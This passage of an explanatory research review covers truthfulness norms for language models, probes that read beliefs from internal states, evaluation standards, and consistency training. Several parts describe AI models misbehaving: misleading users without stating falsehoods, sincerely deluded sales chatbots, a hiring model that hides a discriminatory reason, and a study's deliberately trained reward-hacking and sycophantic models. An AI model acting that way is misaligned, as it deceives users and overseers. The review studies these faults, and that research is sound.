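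To find out whether a model's contradictions come from its training text or have another cause, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on artificial text in which the researcher controls the number of contradictions. If a model trained only on consistent text still contradicted itself, the text couldn't be the cause. They report early results from a companion study by Hase and colleagues, in which a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as largely favourable to the view that rational norms affect models. It seems weak evidence, because a model that only predicted its text would also be expected to reflect how often the text contained contradictions.

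For someone deciding whether to use a model, the problem is less serious than it looks. A doctor who asks it for a dose and gets two incompatible answers needs to know that at least one is wrong. Whether the model was irrational or had correctly learned contradictory text matters mainly to the engineers who have to fix it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a model's beliefs in its internal states instead of its answers. Economists can find out how confident a person is by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can see every number in the model's computation, change some of them, and rerun the same prompt, which nobody can do with a human brain.

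To work out whether a model represents a sentence as true, researchers often use a probe, a small separate program. The probe receives some of the numbers from inside the model while the model processes the sentence, but not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found a belief. An internal state of the model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

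The first is accuracy, which requires that most of the beliefs the probe reports be true on questions the model should be able to answer. Attributing beliefs to a model is meant to explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs would seldom explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since misleading training text could give a model reasonable but false beliefs. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

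Accuracy isn't sufficient, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where being true usually coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had scored well on simple statements, none of which contained "not". When they added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes performed this poorly even after some training on other negated statements, so they were not detecting truth.

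Coherence, the second standard, requires the reported beliefs to be roughly consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if the probe reports credences. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. The probe must also work on combinations of sentences. If it can read the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it must also be able to read the model's belief in both together. Researchers can test coherence even on questions nobody can answer, since a model shouldn't believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is both odd and even.

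Herrmann and Levinstein hold that coherence alone is too weak a requirement because properties other than truth also satisfy it. In a world like ours except that Sydney is Australia's capital, exactly one of any statement and its negation is true, and two statements joined by "and" are true together only if each is true. A probe that tracked "true in the world where Sydney is the capital" would therefore pass every test of coherence. A probe that tracked "believed by most Westerners" might come close to passing. Herrmann and Levinstein found that an earlier method that searched for truth mainly through coherence was fragile in practice.

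Their third standard, uniformity, is met if the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects. Researchers can check a probe on subjects where they know the answers, such as cities and numbers. If the model represents truth the same way across subjects, they can then use the probe where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who treated a model's internal numbers as coordinates and looked for a direction that separated true statements from false ones. The direction seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a matter of convenience, since researchers with better tools might find a pattern that current tools miss.

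The last standard is use, which means that the model must draw on the state when it decides what to output, as people draw on their beliefs. Suppose a prompt describes someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the state that seems to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents the statement as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version, asking a model whether a statement was true and changing the internal state to see whether the answers got worse.

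Use is the standard that separates beliefs from tracks in the snow, which carry information about animals that the snow doesn't use. It is also the hardest standard to test, because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. For example, having more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would tell the user different things. Herrmann and Levinstein say that researchers don't yet have comprehensive tests of use, and they leave open whether any language model has states that meet all four standards.

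None of the four standards depends on the purpose of training. A pre-trained model could meet them all and so count as having beliefs, although Hofweber and colleagues would generally deny that it has any. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness could fail them if its true answers came from many unrelated mechanisms. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach has a practical advantage, because its standards depend on things researchers can measure in the finished model. The two imaginary companies' identical models would always get the same verdict.

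### The case for regulating statements

Models answer questions from the public every day, while researchers are still working on ways to read models' beliefs. A patient who takes a wrong dose on a model's advice suffers the same harm whether or not the model believed what it said. This is a good reason to apply the norms to statements, which anyone can record and check.

Some researchers define belief by what a model says. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, adopt a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that agree with it. They tested this with groups of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepted the first two counted as coherent if it also accepted the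 third. A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect coherence score, so accuracy needs to be tested too, as Ward and colleagues did. Of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and coherent.

In the Mistral family, fine-tuning to follow instructions made no difference to accuracy or coherence. Hofweber and colleagues' claim is about which norms apply to a model, not how well it meets them, so this result doesn't refute it. Such fine-tuning also need not reward truth. But the result does show that two models can give equally coherent answers even if they fall on different sides of a philosophical distinction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions reveal little about belief and that a model might behave differently in other settings.

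In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) make the most developed proposal for regulating what AI systems say. They distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means avoiding statements the system doesn't believe. A system that tells a customer that a dangerous ladder is safe, and believes it, is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the evidence without knowing what the system believes.

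They also warn that a rule requiring only honesty could reward what they call strategic delusion. A ladder company barred from using a lying chatbot could train one that sincerely believes the company's ladders are the safest. The chatbot would then mislead customers without breaking the rule. A truthfulness standard would prohibit the claim, since it is false whatever the chatbot believes.

No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose to forbid negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have known this. The standard resembles the evidence rule, but outsiders judge whether a system has followed it. A chatbot that repeated a rare misprint from a good atlas might not be negligent, but one that invented the capital would be. The standard could become stricter as systems improve. Evans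 and colleagues suggest that institutions evaluate systems before release and in use, and that developers train systems to be truthful with carefully chosen data and human feedback.

### Who would judge, and what they would miss

A standard for statements requires someone to decide which statements are false. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. An online discussion of *Truthful AI* includes a suggestion to make the standards voluntary and let users choose among competing evaluators, and a worry that this could split the internet into separate regimes, each with its own propaganda. Competition limits the power of any one evaluator, but it weakens the standard on disputed questions, because developers or users could look for an evaluator who already agrees with them.

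Honest evaluators are fallible too. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of the proposal, argues that they can't measure whether a system is truthful, only whether it is credible, meaning that it rarely says anything they recognise as badly wrong. A developer who wants to pass the evaluation most efficiently would train for credibility, and a credible system can still be wrong. Hofweber and colleagues' worry about raters therefore applies here. If every evaluator thinks that Sydney is Australia's capital, they will penalise a system that says "Canberra".

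The critique's other main complaint is that a system can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a user expects a system to print "Kittens are cute" only if there has been a nuclear launch. If the system knows that there has been no launch and prints the sentence anyway, checking whether kittens are cute would not reveal that the user had been misled. A less artificial example is the remark that Steve is the kind of man who would wear slippers to a baseball game, which may correct some of the listener's impressions of Steve while creating false ones. Even "I have no idea" can mislead if the user knows that the system is an expert, because the user may conclude that the question is unusually difficult.

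The critique predicts that standards of this kind would do more harm than good in the near future. Banning one method of manipulation may simply lead a system to use others. A chess program that could beat almost anyone would still do so if it weren't allowed to give checkmate with its queen. Meanwhile, users might trust the system more because an evaluator had approved it. The critique acknowledges that it argues only that this outcome is possible, not that it is probable. The argument also assumes that systems will usually have an incentive to mislead people. It is weaker against a standard for systems that make honest mistakes, where false statements are most of the problem.

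The critique does show that a rule about statements can't replace the sincerity rule, because a true statement can be part of an attempt to deceive. To detect such an attempt, an evaluator would need to know what the system believes and what it is trying to make the user believe.

### What developers and governments require

The main developers' written rules combine norms on statements with norms on beliefs. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. Its February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, lists factual accuracy among the basic standards of competence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that in this version, users can override the rules against lying and making factual errors, while expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the weakest level of rule.

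The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to reduce the harm from mistakes, partly by "attempting to avoid factual and reasoning errors" and expressing uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The document therefore asks models to aim for truth, requires them to be sincere, and asks them to express uncertainty, which calibration depends on.

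OpenAI's Model Spec does not promise that models will meet its standards. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and describe a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow it. Tests of behaviour can find factual errors directly, but they are less suited to finding lies, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words.

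The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning. Role-play and persuasive essays that a user requests don't count as sincere assertions. Taken literally, the first requirement assumes that Claude has beliefs. If it has none, the rule either forbids every sincere assertion or applies to nothing. Anthropic can train Claude to act as the rule describes without settling whether it has beliefs, but would need some way of reading those beliefs to confirm that Claude obeys the rule.

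Legal duties of accuracy fall on organisations, so they don't depend on whether a model believes anything. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The privacy group noyb relied on this principle in complaints it filed in 2024 and 2025 about false statements ChatGPT made about individuals. The principle covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a mistake about Australia's capital. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and that acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025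 on how agencies should write these requirements into their contracts. The order applies only to government purchases.

### What would settle the dispute

Norms on beliefs would become practical if researchers could read a model's internal states well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It might reject someone because of their race and cite a respectable reason instead. Each sentence of its explanation could be true, so a check on its statements might find nothing wrong. A reliable reading of the internal states it used would show that the explanation misstated why the model rejected the applicant.

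To test a probe convincingly, researchers would develop it on one subject, such as geography, and then use it without adjustment on another, such as medicine. They would use its readings to predict the model's answers to direct questions and its choices in tasks that depend on the same facts, including cases where the model had a reason to mislead. They would also alter the internal state and check whether the answers and choices changed as the supposed belief implied. Suppose a model's answers to users named Sydney as Australia's capital, but the probe indicated a belief that the capital was Canberra. If the model then sent a letter for the Australian government to Canberra, the probe would have revealed something that the model's answers had concealed.

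If the probe succeeded, regulators could enforce the sincerity rule and would have a reason to look beyond a model's statements. If it worked on only one subject, or predicted nothing that the model's answers didn't already predict, regulators would do better to judge only the statements.

Conversations that change a model's answers would be a particularly good test. Ward and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness stayed constant during a conversation in some settings, but in others it depended on the model's earlier answers, so false answers led to more false answers. If a probe's reading stayed the same while the answers became false, the model would probably still have the true belief but not express it. If the reading changed along with the answers, there would be little reason to think the model had a settled belief for the norms to govern.

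## Whether a more consistent model is a more truthful one

Evaluators can judge a model's statements directly only where they know the right answers. If more consistent models were also more truthful, evaluators could instead check whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, and developers could train it for consistency. Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent forecasting models were generally more accurate, but this doesn't show that making one model more consistent would make it more truthful.

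### When agreement is evidence of truth

The main reason to expect a link between consistency and truthfulness is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose someone asks a model for the date of a battle in two unrelated ways, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. If mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong dates, both answers will be right 36% of the time and will give the same wrong date only 1.6% of the time. At least one answer must be wrong if they differ, but if they agree, they are right about 96% of the time.

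Agreement is weaker evidence when there are fewer ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so with the same 60% accuracy, two matching answers are right only 69% of the time. Agreement may not be evidence at all if both answers come from the same source, such as a book with a misprinted date.

Logic alone can't separate true answers from false ones. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, all of them consistent, and only one set is entirely correct.

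Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested how well one kind of agreement predicts correct answers. Before a question, they added a sentence on the same topic that had no bearing on the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and gave the model a high score if the two sets were similar.

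The table compares this score with two others, averaged over 16 models. One measures agreement when the same question is repeated, and the other is the model's stated confidence. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Added context | Repeated question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
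| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

Agreement was a much better guide than stated confidence on every test, and adding context improved it somewhat. It worked worst on the two multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers can be spread across only a few options, although these tests also differ from the others in subject and difficulty. Because the score compares two sets of answers, a model could score well by guessing in the same proportions with and without the extra sentence.

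### Searching for truth inside a model

If truths are consistent, a researcher might be able to find a model's representation of truth by looking for something inside it that behaves consistently. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method for this called contrast-consistent search. It needs yes-or-no questions but no answers, and it works as follows:

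1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the numbers in its internal state.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the trace left by the final word itself.
4. Train a probe that computes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers and converts it into a probability that the version is true.

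The weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and training looks for the direction with the lowest loss, or penalty. For each question, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The full loss is the average over all questions.

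Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test material. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one option. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%, so the internal states contained a good deal of information that the method didn't find.

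The probe was also less affected by misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe might recover the truth when a model's output was false, at least in this mild case.

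### Why the loss can't tell true from false

The loss stays the same if all the "true" and "false" labels are swapped. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.1 to "Are cats mammals? No". The first term is zero and the second is 0.01. A probe that reversed the two numbers would get the same loss, even though it would give 0.9 to the false answer.

If a pair of probabilities adds up to 1, reversing the labels replaces each p with 1 − p, which exchanges the two numbers. The sum stays at 1 and the smaller number stays the same. A perfect detector of truth and a perfect detector of falsehood therefore both have a loss of zero.

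Burns and colleagues acknowledged this. They scored the probe's answers with the true and false labels both ways round and reported the higher accuracy, so the right answers played a small part in the evaluation. They also pointed out that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle which label means true. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. With the labels reversed, A would count as false and "A and B" as true, which is impossible.

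That remedy rules out a complete reversal but not every false picture of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein observed that the property "true in a world where Sydney is Australia's capital" obeys the rules for "not" and "and", just as truth does.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends well beyond a reversal of all the labels, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing an even number of letters. Such a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with the property, and does the opposite for the rest. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero even though its outputs depend only on the property and not on which answer is true.

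Their second theorem shows how to convert any existing probe into a detector of any such property without changing the loss. In effect, the conversion reverses the labels on only the questions where the probe and the property disagree. The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

The theorems show that such probes are possible, but not that training will produce them. For example, a simple weighted sum may be unable to detect whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training produces in practice, mostly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

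In one experiment, researchers trained probes to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many had learned to detect the added word instead, some with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic version added a remark, chosen at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described her views only in general terms, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts those views covered. A probe that follows a character's opinion would be of little use for detecting whether a model is repeating something it has reason to reject.

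Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical method, which looks for the direction along which the internal states vary most, made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search, even though it has no term for consistency. Much of the original success therefore seems to have come from pairing each question with both answers, which made truth stand out when no other feature did.

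Later work tried to deal with those other features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Researchers have also added more logical constraints or used the language model's own predictions to choose between consistent sets of answers.

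### Adding more constraints

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, took the first of these approaches. Their program, LOVER, has a model solve a problem several times and then judges which solution is right. It reads the model's internal states, as contrast-consistent search does, but it isn't limited to yes-or-no questions. Training uses no correct answers and imposes three requirements:

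- "This solution is true" and "this solution is false" should get opposite verdicts.
- Solutions that reach the same final answer should get the same verdict.
- Exactly one of the different final answers should be right.

The last requirement was essential. Without it, LOVER tended to label every solution true, which satisfies the other two requirements but is useless. The requirement also rules out completely reversed labels when there are more than two answers. If a model gives five different answers and one is right, reversing the labels would mark the other four as true.

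On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LOVER chose the right answer 80.0% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the most common answer gave 76.0%, and a version of LOVER trained on correct answers gave 83.2%. With a Mistral model, LOVER scored 53.1%, the most common answer 43.8%, and the trained version 61.2%. Across their tests, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.3 points over picking the most common answer. But with a Qwen model on HotpotQA, a test of general knowledge, LOVER scored 82.8% and the most common answer 83.4%.

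LOVER did best when it added up its scores for all the solutions that reached the same answer, which gave more common answers an advantage. When it used only the single highest-scoring solution, it was no better on average than picking the most common answer. Much of its success therefore depends on wrong solutions reaching different answers. The requirement that exactly one answer is right also assumes that the model found the right answer at least once. If every solution is wrong, the requirement still pushes LOVER to rate one of their answers as correct.

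### Replacing labels with a model's own predictions

Developers normally fine-tune a model on questions that people have labelled with the right answers. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model to produce the labels instead. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels without obvious contradictions, in which each label is easy to predict from the others.

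In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every question and a program removes any contradictions. The program divides the questions into groups, trains a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group it left out. After doing this for each group, it removes any new contradictions and repeats the process with the updated labels. A label tends to change if it conflicts with the prediction of the copy trained on the other groups.

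*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and several related methods have matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels. Its explanation is that, among consistent sets of answers, the methods favour those to which a pre-trained model assigns a high probability as a whole, and that pre-training on a vast body of text makes the model the best available guide to what is probable.

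This partly answers the objection that many false pictures of the world are consistent. A picture in which Sydney is Australia's capital is consistent, but a model trained on thousands of pages about Canberra gives it a low probability. However, the model's probabilities depend on its training text, so the most probable set of answers may include common mistakes. The paper describes the whole process as semi-supervised because the search for coherent answers, which uses no labels, is only one part of a longer training process.

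In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) adapted Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that changes one variable at a time, to search more effectively for consistent answers. The model starts with an answer to every question. The program then repeatedly picks a question at random, shows the model the other questions and their current answers in random order, and has it answer the chosen question again. For example, a model may first accept both that Polaris is the brightest star in the sky and that the North Star is not. When it sees the second answer while reconsidering the first, it can use the fact that Polaris is the North Star.

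Choi and colleagues tested two models on two tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether claims are true, including many that repeat common misconceptions. In the GSM8K task, it judges whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 3 32B |
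|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim alone | 58.8 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 60.4 |
| One pass through 64 claims | 72.0 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Internal coherence maximisation | 70.1 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 78.7 |
| Gibbs sampling | 74.4 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 86.9 |

Gibbs sampling was the most accurate method in every case. Choi and colleagues left out the checks for contradictions in Wen and colleagues' method, so the comparison doesn't fully test it. They say these checks assume access to the correct labels. If so, the original method depends on labels more than its name suggests.

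Most of the improvement came from a single pass without revision. In this "one pass" method, the model judges 64 claims one after another in random order and sees its earlier judgements as it goes. This raised accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and Gibbs sampling, which revises judgements repeatedly, added a further 2 to 10. Seeing other claims may help a model work out what sort of judgement the task calls for, even if none of the claims contradict each other. With only four claims at a time, Gibbs sampling did slightly worse than a single pass for OLMo on TruthfulQA, at 66.4% against 68.0%.

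Gibbs sampling also takes far more computation than a single pass, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Even so, both tasks show that consistency can make a model's judgements more accurate without an answer key, if those judgements already tend to be true.

### Training models that already have a fault

Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself across related questions or repeated samples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained 108 models to misbehave. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to see whether the faults grew or shrank.

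The 108 models came from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Africa and Mani gave each one four faults, one at a time. They repeated this five times for the five smaller models and once for the two largest. The faults were:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
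- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong.

The sycophancy test bears directly on truthfulness, because a sycophantic model assents to a falsehood. Africa and Mani trained the models on about 20 problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The user was always right, and the model always confirmed the answer. In the test, the user was wrong, for example proposing 8 for 48 and 18, where the answer is 6. Before consistency training, the models confirmed the wrong answer about 78% of the time on average.

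Five of the seven methods have the model generate new answers to a set of questions and then train on them. They differ in how they choose or improve those answers:

- **Self-confidence** generates three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three answers by different procedures, and a separate model picks the best.
- **Multi-view consistency** keeps an answer only if it matches the one the model gives in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
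- **Self-refinement** has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer together with its score.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition that might bias the answer, such as the user's opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the biased prompt as it does to the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal states on the biased prompt to match those on the plain one.

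The table shows the average change in how often the smaller models misbehaved, in percentage points. A negative number means that the fault shrank.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
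| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often each fault shrank. Emergent misalignment shrank in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation shrank in half, as expected if the training made no systematic difference. Sycophancy shrank in only 25%.

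The large effects of BCT and ACT call for some caution. After these two methods, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. After the other methods, they averaged about 52%. Some of the models may have stopped hacking rewards because they had lost the ability to do most tasks, although the paper's averages for general ability aren't fully consistent.

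### The condition for making a fault worse

Africa and Mani also derived a condition under which choosing among answers makes a fault more likely. Suppose a method generates k answers to a question, gives each a score s, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η(s) never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and a larger k never lowers that risk. If η(s) never rises with s, choosing the highest-scoring answer never increases the risk, and neither does a larger k.

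For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. If the method picks the highest-scoring of three answers, at least one has a high score seven times in eight, so the chosen answer is sycophantic 57.5% of the time. With more answers to choose from, the figure approaches 60%.

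The condition is mathematically sound but explained little of the results. In most cases, faults were about equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so choosing between them should have made little difference. Generating only one answer, which leaves nothing to choose, often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing from several. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was training on the newly generated answers, which differed from the model's usual output whichever the method chose.

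Sycophancy seems to be a partial exception. As a baseline, Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most probable answers, without scoring, choosing or refining them. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average but left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while the five answer-generating methods increased sycophancy by 4.1 points on average. The extra steps therefore appear to contribute to sycophancy, but the evidence is weak, because in comparisons of matching runs only multi-view consistency was worse than the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

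Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary and strengthens faults that are stable. The reward-hacking answers took many forms, whereas the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. When models of two sizes answered the same questions, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The two largest models fit this explanation less clearly, because their reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and didn't shrink in any of the ten runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack rewards more uniformly, but they didn't test this.

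A sycophantic model can answer each user consistently and still contradict itself across users. If it confirms whatever number the user proposes, it will tell one user that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and another that it is 9. Repeating or reformatting either conversation won't expose the contradiction, because the model agrees with the user each time. Someone would have to compare its answers across users or ask the question without proposing an answer.

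### When consistency training reduces sycophancy

BCT and ACT both make this comparison. Chua and colleagues proposed BCT, and Irpan and colleagues (2025) developed ACT in *Consistency training helps stop sycophancy and jailbreaks*. Both groups used their methods to reduce sycophancy. Suppose a model correctly answers 7 when asked for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, but answers 14 when a user suggests it. Training the model to respond to both prompts in the same way should teach it to answer 7 even when the user suggests 14.

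Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between these results and their own to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answer plain prompts without sycophancy, so training spread this good behaviour to the biased prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to plain prompts, so training spread the sycophancy.

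Their results for ordinary fine-tuning support this. With the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pre-trained. It barely changed (−0.2 points) in the version that Meta had also fine-tuned to follow instructions, partly with human feedback.

The explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT themselves. In Africa and Mani's example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor and doesn't propose an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. Their models' low scores on general knowledge suggest that the training may instead have damaged the models' ability to do the arithmetic, leaving agreement as the easiest response. The evidence is also weaker for BCT than for ACT. Sycophancy shrank in 7 of 20 runs with BCT, which could easily be chance, and in only 2 of 20 with ACT.

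Africa and Mani recommend that developers correct sycophancy before they use consistency training, and test for faults again afterwards. For methods that use pairs of prompts, a developer could also first test the model on the plain prompts, using questions with known answers. If the model gets those wrong, the training will teach it to repeat the mistakes more reliably.

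## Whether a model can avoid falsehood without refusing to answer

A model that says nothing makes no errors, so the practical question is how many right answers developers have to give up to remove the wrong ones. They lose fewer if they can also teach the model more, or make it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. How much these improvements can help depends on why models produce falsehoods.

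### Why error-free text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that pre-training would lead to errors like this even if the training text contained no mistakes.

The proof connects generating statements with classifying them. Take a finite set of plausible statements, some true and some false. Half the items in a test come from true text, and the other half are false statements picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues show that

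err ≥ 2 × cls − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, cls is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of true text.

The bound comes from two kinds of mistake:

1. The model may accept false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of the false statements generates one of them at least 10% of the time.
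2. The model may reject true statements. Suppose these make up 10% of the true text. If δ is zero, the model gives 10% of its own probability to statements it rejects. If true statements are few compared with false ones, they can take up little of this, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to false statements.

In this example, the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and generates a falsehood about 20% of the time.

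The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, but it assumes nothing about the model's design. A second version, for models that answer questions, also assumes that the questions come in the same mix as in training. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 2/364, because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

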